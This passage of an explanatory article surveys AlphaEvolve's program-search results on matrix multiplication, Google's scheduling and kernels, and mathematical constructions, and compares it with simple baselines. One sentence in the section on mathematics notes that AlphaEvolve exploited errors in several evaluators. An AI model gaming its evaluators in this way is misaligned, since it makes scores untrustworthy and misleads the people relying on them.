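m2 = (a21 + a22) b11               c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 (b12 − b22)               c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)               c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
```

For example, c12 = m3 + m5 = a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22, which leaves a11·b12 + a12·b22, as it should.

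Finding such a method is the same as breaking up a three-dimensional table of numbers, or *tensor*. Number the entries of A, B and C, and let T[p, q, r] be 1 if the product a_p·b_q is part of c_r, and 0 otherwise. For 2 by 2 matrices, T measures 4 by 4 by 4 and contains eight 1s. For 4 by 4 matrices, it measures 16 by 16 by 16 and contains 64. A *decomposition* writes T as a sum of R simple terms:

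T[p, q, r] = Σ_s u_s[p] · v_s[q] · w_s[r], for s = 1, …, R

Substituting this into the definition of the matrix product gives

c_r = Σ_s w_s[r] · (Σ_p u_s[p]·a_p) · (Σ_q v_s[q]·b_q)

For each s, the first bracket is a fixed combination of entries of A, and the second is a fixed combination of entries of B. Multiplying the two brackets is the only step that multiplies one unknown number by another, and the rest is addition and scaling by constants. A decomposition with R terms therefore gives a method that uses R multiplications, and the smallest possible R is the tensor's *rank*. In Strassen's third term, u picks out a11, v picks out b12 − b22, and w adds the product to c12 and c22.

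A decomposition is hard to find but easy to check by adding up the terms and comparing the sum with T. Nobody knows the minimum number of terms even for 3 by 3 matrices.

### How AlphaEvolve searched for decompositions

Here AlphaEvolve evolved a search algorithm. The researchers gave it a standard numerical method, which starts from random values for u, v and w and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the sum closer to T. The evaluator ran each evolved version on several matrix sizes, with several random starting points for each. It returned the lowest number of terms reached and the share of starting points that reached it. The second score made it possible to identify a more reliable algorithm before it had found a shorter decomposition.

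Numerical methods usually end with approximate values such as 0.4998. The evaluator rounded every value to the nearest integer or half-integer so that the resulting method would be exact. The model was also prompted to write algorithms whose final values were close to integers or half-integers.

Novikov and colleagues show how the search algorithm changed over 15 successive edits. The evolved code adds random noise to help the search escape dead ends, then reduces part of that noise as the run proceeds. It gradually increases a penalty for values far from any integer or half-integer, and it sometimes replaces values at random. These techniques are familiar in numerical optimization, though the combination is elaborate. The starting program already used complex numbers, which mattered for the 4 by 4 result.

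In 14 cases, AlphaEvolve beat the lowest number of multiplications that the team had found in earlier work. It saved one multiplication in seven cases and two multiplications in five others. It saved three when multiplying a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 matrix (from 66 to 63) and a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 6 matrix (from 93 to 90). For 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 matrices, it only matched the best known counts of 23 and 93.

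The 4 by 4 case attracted the most attention. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022, DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor reached 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which include the real numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't correspond to tensor decompositions and can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

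### What one multiplication is worth

Saving one multiplication matters most when the method is applied repeatedly. Two large matrices can be multiplied by cutting each into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks and treating the blocks as entries. Each multiplication in the method then becomes a product of two smaller matrices, which the same method can compute in turn. This works because every product in a decomposition keeps the part from A on the left and the part from B on the right, and swapping the order of two matrices generally changes their product.

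If the 4 by 4 method uses R multiplications and the matrices have N = 4^k rows, the total is R^k, which equals N^(log₄ R). Additions don't affect this exponent as long as R exceeds 16, because adding two blocks takes far less work than multiplying them. The exponents are

log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 and log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792

For matrices with 4,096 rows, using the method at all six levels saves about 12% of the multiplications, since (48/49)^6 ≈ 0.88. Halving the number of multiplications would take 34 levels, which would require matrices with about 3 × 10^20 rows.

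The practical benefit is even smaller when additions are counted. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) presents a complete procedure that takes about 10.84·N^2.7925 operations of all kinds, while Strassen's formulas as printed above take about 7·N^2.807. The 48-multiplication procedure therefore needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about six trillion rows. A further reformulation by Dumas and colleagues lowers the leading constant to 7, but they say memory use and scheduling still need work before the method is practical.

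### Later work on the 4 by 4 case

The main achievement of Dumas and colleagues was to remove the complex numbers. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

One can therefore transform A and B, multiply them with any known method, and undo the transformation. The result is another method with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. In this way, they found a variant of AlphaEvolve's method that uses only rational coefficients and works in any number system that allows division by 2. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, independently reached the same result. Then *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) described a variant that is less affected by rounding errors. In these cases, people used algebra to make an exact result from the loop more useful.

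AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48. Novikov and colleagues say it was, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* also credits it. But Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result six months earlier, in November 2024. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique. Moran and colleagues found that his method isn't related to AlphaEvolve's and can't be written without complex numbers, so the two are separate discoveries. If Kaporin was first, reaching 48 didn't require a language model, although it was AlphaEvolve's version that led to a rational method.

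Nobody has found a method with 47 multiplications for complex or rational matrices. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of a catalog of such methods, still listed 48 as the fewest known in November 2026. Epoch AI includes finding a 47-multiplication method among its open problems and considers 48 unlikely to be the minimum.

Records for other matrix sizes have improved faster, often without language models. One approach treats each known decomposition as a point in a network and moves to neighboring ones by small algebraic changes that keep the sum correct. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used AlphaEvolve's decompositions as some of its starting points and added moves between different matrix sizes. By June 2026, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) had used this approach to improve the multiplication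 counts for 207 sizes compared with its own earlier catalog. A specialized search can evidently make a lot of progress on a problem once its structure is well understood.

### The exponent is 9/4

The record for very large matrices was already well ahead of the 48-multiplication method. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω, is the smallest power of N that any method's operation count can approach as N grows. Coppersmith and Winograd showed in 1990 that ω is below 2.376, far less than the 48-multiplication method's 2.792. Their approach, the laser method, proves that a fast algorithm exists without searching for decompositions of one small tensor, and every improvement over the next three and a half decades built on it.

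AlphaEvolve did contribute to one of those improvements. In the laser method's latest form, a bound on ω comes from solving an optimization problem, and any valid solution gives a valid bound. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) first wrote a faster optimizer that could handle 7 million variables, up from about 25,000 in earlier work. This lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve edit the optimizer, running each edited version for about five hours on one graphics processor. This lowered the bound by another 0.000065, so AlphaEvolve accounts for about 40% of the gain. They rechecked the solution with exact fractions to rule out numerical error.

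Dupont and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas. Within two months, OpenAI released AI-generated work that supplied them. Maier (2026) traces the sequence in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI reported a bound below 2.258 in late September, then released a proof on October 2 that ω is at most 9/4. The proof draws on how polynomial multiplication behaves in Strassen's general theory of tensors. Several outside researchers then proved the bound themselves or extended it, and Shpilka (2026) turned it into an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

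On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. The proof starts from the assumption that a better method exists. As Maier explains, using that method repeatedly would shrink certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. A Lean version of the result covers the exponent itself.

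| Result | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 |
| Strassen, 1969 (49 multiplications for 4 by 4) | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 (48 multiplications for 4 by 4) | 2.792 |
| Best laser-method bound before August 2026 | 2.371339 |
| Dupont and colleagues, August 2026 | 2.371177 |
| OpenAI, October 2026; proved optimal in November | 2.25 |

The step from 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 750 times as large as the one Dupont and colleagues made. Their loop had an excellent evaluator, since every valid solution gave a true bound. But the loop could only find bounds obtainable with the laser method, and a better optimizer would not have led to a different theory.

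The exact exponent gives only a weak lower bound for the 4 by 4 problem. A method with R multiplications shows that ω is at most log₄ R. Since ω is 9/4, R must be at least 4^(9/4), or about 22.6. This rules out methods with 22 or fewer multiplications but doesn't settle whether 47 is possible. The exact exponent also doesn't make everyday computing faster, because it describes growth for enormous matrices and ignores constant factors.

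### Engineering results at Google

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to four parts of Google's computing systems. Google made all the measurements, but the paper explains how the company checked each one. In each case, the team had a way to prevent faster candidates from giving wrong results.

The first was job scheduling. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each job to a machine with enough free processing power and memory. A machine that runs out of memory while most of its processors are idle can't accept more jobs, so the idle processors are wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that ranks the available machines:

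score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms contribute the highest score when c and m are equal. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 20 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would leave it with 18 cores but only 8 gigabytes. The rule therefore picks the first machine, which keeps that machine's remaining resources in balance.

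During the search, the evaluator was a simulator that used past workloads from Google's data centers. The team then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, deployed it across all of Google's machines, and measured the effect. On average, it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise go to waste. The live measurement is the strongest evidence, since a simulator can leave out something important. However, the paper gives only the average and no margin of error. The rule can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. The team preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task partly because engineers can read and debug a few lines of code.

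The second task was to speed up a *kernel*, a low-level routine that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real chips. The matrix shapes were collected from actual use. Half of them guided the search, and the other half was held out for testing. The new rule made the kernels 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the kernels take up about a twentieth of the training time. Changing the tile size doesn't change the mathematical operation, so the results stay correct.

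AlphaEvolve also worked on attention, the central computation in most current language models. It edited code that a compiler had already optimized and that people don't normally edit by hand. It made the attention kernel 32% faster for one heavily used model configuration, and the steps before and after the kernel 15% faster. Such edits can easily introduce mistakes, so the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. Because random inputs can miss rare errors, human experts also had to confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input.

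The fourth result is the weakest. AlphaEvolve found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the software that later converts such designs into physical circuits found the same improvement independently. AlphaEvolve found it earlier, but this example doesn't show that it made the chip better.

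### What Google reported in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes much wider use of the system, including as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. It reduced the extra data written to storage by Spanner, Google's large database, by 20%. It also suggested compiler changes that cut the space software takes up by nearly 9%.

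The only evidence for these claims is the company's own report, which gives percentages without describing the tests, the spread of the results or the number of failed attempts. It also quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the new chips, but it doesn't name the circuit, so it is unclear whether this is a new result or the one from 2025 that other software had also found.

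The same caution applies to most of the results outside Google's infrastructure. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88% of power-grid problems, up from 14%. Among commercial customers, it reports that Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, Schrödinger made its molecular simulations about four times as fast, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%. Staff at Schrödinger and at PacBio, which makes DNA sequencers, endorse the results in the report, but these endorsements are weak evidence of the size of the effects because they come from customers in a supplier's announcement.

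Technical papers cover some of the later work, including the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent. Another paper, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, covers programs that compute on encrypted data. Held-out workloads and live measurements support the 0.7% gain in scheduling, but Google's report gives no comparable evidence for the Spanner, cache and compiler figures.

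## What program search has found across mathematics

The AlphaEvolve results described so far are mostly successes that Google chose to publish. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports every outcome of trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, including failures and attempts that the team quickly gave up. The team consisted of two researchers at Google DeepMind and two university mathematicians, one of them Terence Tao.

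### The 67 problems

The team took solved and unsolved problems from the literature, mainly in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most, the goal is to find the best possible value of some number, such as the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, where the record had been 592. This proves that the maximum is at least 593. Proving that it is no higher requires an argument that covers all arrangements, which AlphaEvolve was not designed to produce. The best known upper bound in 11 dimensions is 868.

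According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of these fields, needed a day or two.

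A match with the best known result can mean several things. For some problems, mathematicians had already proved the best value, so AlphaEvolve could only match it. On one classical inequality, it produced the right function almost at once, probably because the language model recognized the problem. For other problems, such as Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices, the team hoped for a counterexample, but AlphaEvolve only matched the known bound. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the search could have missed a counterexample.

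AlphaEvolve fell far short of the known results on some problems. In one problem by Paul Erdős, the task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any d, the running total of every d-th term from the start stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 before it slowed down, and 380 after the team suggested a type of sequence to try.

### One case or all cases

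For most record attempts, the team used what they call *search mode*, in which AlphaEvolve evolves a search procedure, as it did for the matrix decompositions. Calling a language model is slow and expensive, but the procedure the model writes can then test millions of constructions with little compute.

One success was a set of points on a 64 by 64 grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but had failed to find one after many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found a set of that size in a few days. The team had advised it that the best sets were probably almost symmetric, with most of their points near the edge.

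Search mode finds solutions for the chosen sizes, but they usually don't reveal a pattern that extends to other sizes. In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve must write a program that builds a solution for any size n, and the evaluator averages the program's scores over many values of n. The model receives its best solutions for small n and can try to extend the pattern. Georgiev and colleagues found that showing the model only small cases led to more general programs than showing it more data.

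How far a program generalizes also depends on which cases count toward its score. On a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found a construction that is optimal for every perfect square, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

### Kakeya sets: from a program to a formal proof

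The finite-field Kakeya problem shows how a program can lead to a theorem. For a prime p, the problem concerns the p³ points (x, y, z) whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic done modulo p. Each line has p points. A *Kakeya set* contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible.

The team used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. One of the resulting constructions works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Rearranged slightly, the main part of the set consists of all points for which both of these numbers are squares modulo p:

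x² + y + z + g and x² + y − z + g, where g = (p − 1)/4

Just over half of the numbers modulo p are squares (counting 0), so about a quarter of the points pass both tests. To see why they contain so many lines, follow the line (t, y₀ + bt, z₀ + ct) as t varies. The two numbers become

t² + (b + c)t + (y₀ + z₀ + g) and t² + (b − c)t + (y₀ − z₀ + g)

For any b and c, one can choose y₀ and z₀ so that these equal (t + (b + c)/2)² and (t + (b − c)/2)². Both are then squares for every t, so the whole line is in the set. This covers every direction in which x changes, and the construction adds some points with x = 0 to cover the remaining directions.

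The set has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which is 53 out of 125 for p = 5. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the new one improves only the smaller terms.

The evaluator could measure the set only for particular primes, so the general formula needed a proof. The team gave AlphaEvolve's constructions to Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, which worked out formulas for their sizes and proved them in ordinary mathematical language. The team then compared the formulas with the measured sizes for several primes. For one construction, they also used AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, to translate Deep Think's proof into Lean. This was possible because the proof used long but fairly elementary counting, and Lean's mathematical library contained everything the proof needed.

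In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with about p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 points, with an error term that grows like p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof explained the error by linking the count to elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The number of points on such a curve modulo p is close to p, but the difference varies irregularly from one prime to the next. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and without an exact formula the team couldn't compare Deep Think's result with measured sizes, so they had to check the proof by hand.

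Apart from a three-dimensional slice, the four-dimensional set also turned out to be a known construction in different coordinates, although the team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper that describes it. They think conventional experiments could have found it too, but would have taken much longer.

### Nikodym sets and the effect of a hint

In a *Nikodym set*, every point of the space has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is again to make the set small by leaving out as many points as possible. For a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q·log q. Ignoring constant factors, for q = 101² that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million.

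The team then repeated the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2) points but not how to do it. The system immediately began to find sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually it reached the full amount. The team knew the right target because the problem was already solved. The experiment doesn't show whether an optimistic guess would help as much on an open problem, where nobody can be sure that a target is attainable. In *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, Tao (2025) credits Ferdinand Ihringer with noticing that the construction is a special case of a known one.

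The three-dimensional problem led to a new theorem, though people did most of the work. AlphaEvolve's construction removed eight curved surfaces from the space, each with about q² points. Deep Think extended the idea to more surfaces and estimated that one could remove about 2q²·log q points, but described its argument as not rigorous. The mathematicians then found a short proof that one can remove the same number of points by choosing them at random.

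Tao then asked which surfaces are best to remove. Every point needs at least one line that avoids all the removed surfaces. By Deep Think's estimate, a typical line misses a surface of degree 2 with probability 1/2, one of degree 3 with probability 1/3, and one of high degree with probability about 0.37. Surfaces of degree 2 therefore block the fewest lines. Each point has about q² lines through it, so one can remove k such surfaces as long as q²·(1/2)^k stays above 1, which means k can reach about 2.89·log q.

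Deep Think pointed out that most lines through a point on such a surface meet the surface again, which this estimate ignores. Tao dealt with this problem by putting some removed points back at random and making other changes that no AI system had suggested. He proved that one can leave out about 2.44·q²·log q points when q is odd, and left the constant 2.89 as a conjecture. AlphaEvolve's surfaces do not appear in the final construction, but Tao says the computer explorations were instrumental in finding it.

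### Where the tool works and where it doesn't

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find. These constructions typically combine standard ideas in a way that takes a lot of trial and error. The researchers say AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

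AlphaEvolve sometimes needed a person to supply even standard ideas. In one problem, the aim is to find a small set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve could not beat the best known bound of 2.6571 until the team showed it code for a classical construction, the Singer difference sets. It then lowered the bound to 2.6390. In general, AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the subject wrote the prompt.

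As with FunSearch, the score has to reward near misses. In the search for seven equal cylinders that all touch one another, the team measured how far each pair was from touching instead of counting the touching pairs, and the search became faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve also exploited errors in several evaluators (see the section on loopholes).

A correct score can still mislead when the question is about what happens as numbers grow without limit. In a problem about sums and products modulo p, AlphaEvolve's results for primes around a billion seemed to beat the known growth rate. The team's analysis showed that this advantage appeared only because the primes were too small, and that it would disappear for much larger ones.

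Georgiev and colleagues suggest that mathematicians could one day label problems "AlphaEvolve-hard" if the system makes no progress on them. But one sentence in a prompt changed the outcome of their Nikodym experiment, so a failed search may be due more to the prompt than to the difficulty of the problem.

### How long the records lasted

A valid construction stays valid, but several of AlphaEvolve's records didn't last long. One example concerns sets of integers that have many more differences than sums. A set U that contains 0 and no negative numbers gives the bound

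1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2·max U + 1)

provided it has no more than 2·max U + 1 differences. Here |U − U| is the number of different values one can get by subtracting two members of U, and |U + U| is the number one can get by adding them. The set {0, 1, 3} has seven differences and six sums, which gives 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. Mathematicians had reached 1.1447 with much larger sets. AlphaEvolve found one with 54,265 members that gives 1.1584. Within months, other researchers had reached 1.1731 by returning to methods closer to the older constructions. Their improvement on AlphaEvolve's bound was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's improvement on the previous one.

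The results of this competition varied by problem:

| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve's first record | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences and sums (higher is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | Others reached 1.1731 |
| Autocorrelation, first inequality (lower is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | A thorough attempt with other methods found no improvement |
| Autocorrelation, second inequality (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | Others reached 0.9016, then AlphaEvolve 0.961 |
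| Circles in a square, total of the radii | Earlier packings | Better in the third decimal | Others refined it, then AlphaEvolve passed them |

On the second autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve overtook its rivals after its team saw the rivals' result and ran the system for longer. It found that the rivals' type of method, which follows the slope of the score, also worked well on this problem.

AlphaEvolve also searched for ways to write N! (the product of all whole numbers up to N) as a product of N factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. It beat an existing program for 20 values of N. Researchers later calculated the true optimum for those values with integer programming, a standard optimization technique. AlphaEvolve had reached the optimum in 10 of the 20 cases, and in the others its smallest factor was at most three below it. A conventional method designed for the problem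 performed better than AlphaEvolve.

Theorems that resulted from the search are less likely to be surpassed than numerical records. Besides Tao's result on Nikodym sets, one came from a problem about the roots of polynomials. The team believed they knew exactly which inequalities of a certain form were true, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm this. The search instead indicated that slightly stronger inequalities hold. The team had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to sum to zero. They conjectured the stronger inequalities, and another mathematician soon proved them.

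### What search adds when models can prove theorems

When the team ran these experiments in 2025, AlphaEvolve could do things that general-purpose models could not, but that has changed. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and had a solution by October. According to the published solutions, an AI system contributed the key mathematics in 55 of them. The 110 include Sendov's conjecture, which is also one of the 67 problems. The conjecture is that if all the roots of a polynomial lie within distance 1 of the origin, each root is within distance 1 of a point where the polynomial's slope is zero. AlphaEvolve found the polynomials already known to reach this limit, and no others. A search like this could disprove the conjecture by finding a counterexample, but it could not prove it.

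General models can also find explicit constructions. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* that Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Their own benchmark, HorizonMath, contains 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. Some require an exact formula for a number known only approximately. Others require a construction better than the best published one, or an object that nobody has found. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new solutions. The benchmark checks constructions exactly, and it accepts a formula that agrees with the known value to as many as 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

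Most leading models still score below 10% on HorizonMath. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 of the recently solved problems without internet access, and the best agent solved seven. Most of the successes were on three problems with short constructions. With internet access, agents solved up to 27, but nearly always after finding the published solution.

Search is useful even before anyone knows what to prove. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), Tao says that mathematicians can now quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, or check which objects come closest to breaking it, and that this makes rigorous proofs easier to find. Search can also turn up something nobody was looking for. According to Quanta Magazine, five mathematicians wanted examples of a quantity that measures the complexity of certain networks, which show how one ordering of a deck of cards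 can be turned into another. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. By studying the short version, the group discovered that these networks contain enormous hypercubes (cubes in many dimensions), which researchers had overlooked for 50 years.

The other remaining use is large-scale search with a method people already understand. An elliptic curve's *rank* is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its rational points, those whose coordinates are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one with rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports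 in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the record in days.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported that by November, people using AI had searched about 10^19 curves and found three with rank at least 32. All the new records rely on a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, has since found several other surfaces that work about as well. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding record curves cannot show that they do. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three, thinks any progress on that question would need "some kind of genuine new idea".

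## Which parts of program search do the work

AlphaEvolve combines a language model, an evolutionary search and a problem that people have carefully set up. A new record shows that the combination works, but not how much each part contributed. Researchers can test this with an *ablation*, in which they remove one part of the system, run it again and compare the results.

### AlphaEvolve's ablations

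Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two problems, matrix decompositions and kissing numbers (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). To remove evolution, they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of programs from the database. To remove context, they left the background material out of the prompt. The full system beat both reduced versions on both problems. On matrix decompositions, they also tried using only a small language model, switching off prompt evolution, and letting the system change only one function instead of the whole file. Each change made the results worse.

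This evidence is fairly thin. It covers two problems with three runs each, and the paper presents only curves of an averaged score. Removing evolution took away both the record of earlier programs and the preference for good ones, so the model had to get from a poor starting program to an excellent one in a single step. The ablation therefore shows that building on earlier attempts helps, but not that a system needs islands or elaborate rules for choosing parents. Testing that requires a comparison with a simpler method that uses the same model, prompt and budget.

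The ablations also did not vary the problem statements. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its discoveries and advised the team on how to formulate them.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from the company Sakana AI. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni was an intern there, so they had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

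*Independent sampling* repeatedly sends the model the same prompt and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* starts with 20 programs. To generate each program in the next round, it randomly picks three that ran successfully in the previous round and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten rounds it starts over from scratch. Neither baseline selects parent programs by score. Only sequential sampling is a closed loop, though a crude one.

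Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for model calls. All used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained very little expert knowledge. In one of the problems, Erdős's minimum overlap, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups occurs too often.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
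|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Differences and sums of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
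| 16 points, largest distance over smallest | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| 11 points, area of the smallest triangle | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square, total of the radii | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling beat it on two and lost on five. At this budget, ShinkaEvolve's extra components made no clear difference compared with sequential sampling. Independent sampling looks somewhat weaker, which fits AlphaEvolve's ablation.

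The kissing number is the striking exception, since AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both baselines stopped at 438. Gideoni and colleagues point out that language models tend to write out the sphere positions directly, at least at first, instead of extending a known construction, so gradual improvement should help on this problem. Yet ShinkaEvolve, which improves its programs gradually, did worst. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, and either could explain the gap. This suggests that a $20 search is weak evidence of what a long one can reach.

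Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each. Another run could easily reverse some of the closer results.

### Hints and formulations

ShinkaEvolve comes with its own prompt for the circle problem, which gives the best known total, suggests circles of different sizes, and names a suitable optimization routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in three out of three runs with this prompt and in one out of three with the minimal prompt. With only six runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompt had no effect, four successes in six runs would include all three runs with ShinkaEvolve's own prompt a fifth of the time. Still, the result agrees with the Nikodym experiment, in which a single sentence greatly changed AlphaEvolve's results.

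The same hints lowered the baselines' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tends to make. If so, comparing systems that each use their own prompt partly measures how well the developers wrote their hints.

The formulation of the problem had a larger effect. In the uncertainty inequality, A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which a function f is never negative. The aim is to make A(f) times the same quantity for f's Fourier transform (its description in terms of frequencies) as small as possible. Any allowed function gives an upper bound on the minimum. AlphaEvolve searched among functions of the form

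f(x) = Σ α_n · H_4n(√(2π)·x) · e^(−πx²), for n = 0, …, 3

where the H are fixed polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, and the search chooses the numbers α. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so the product is just A(f)². Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with this formulation, and every search method in the table reached 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then let n run up to 7 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, roughly 20 times the improvement from search within the old one. Restricting a problem made the results worse. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods reached the same total of 2.514, well below the usual 2.636.

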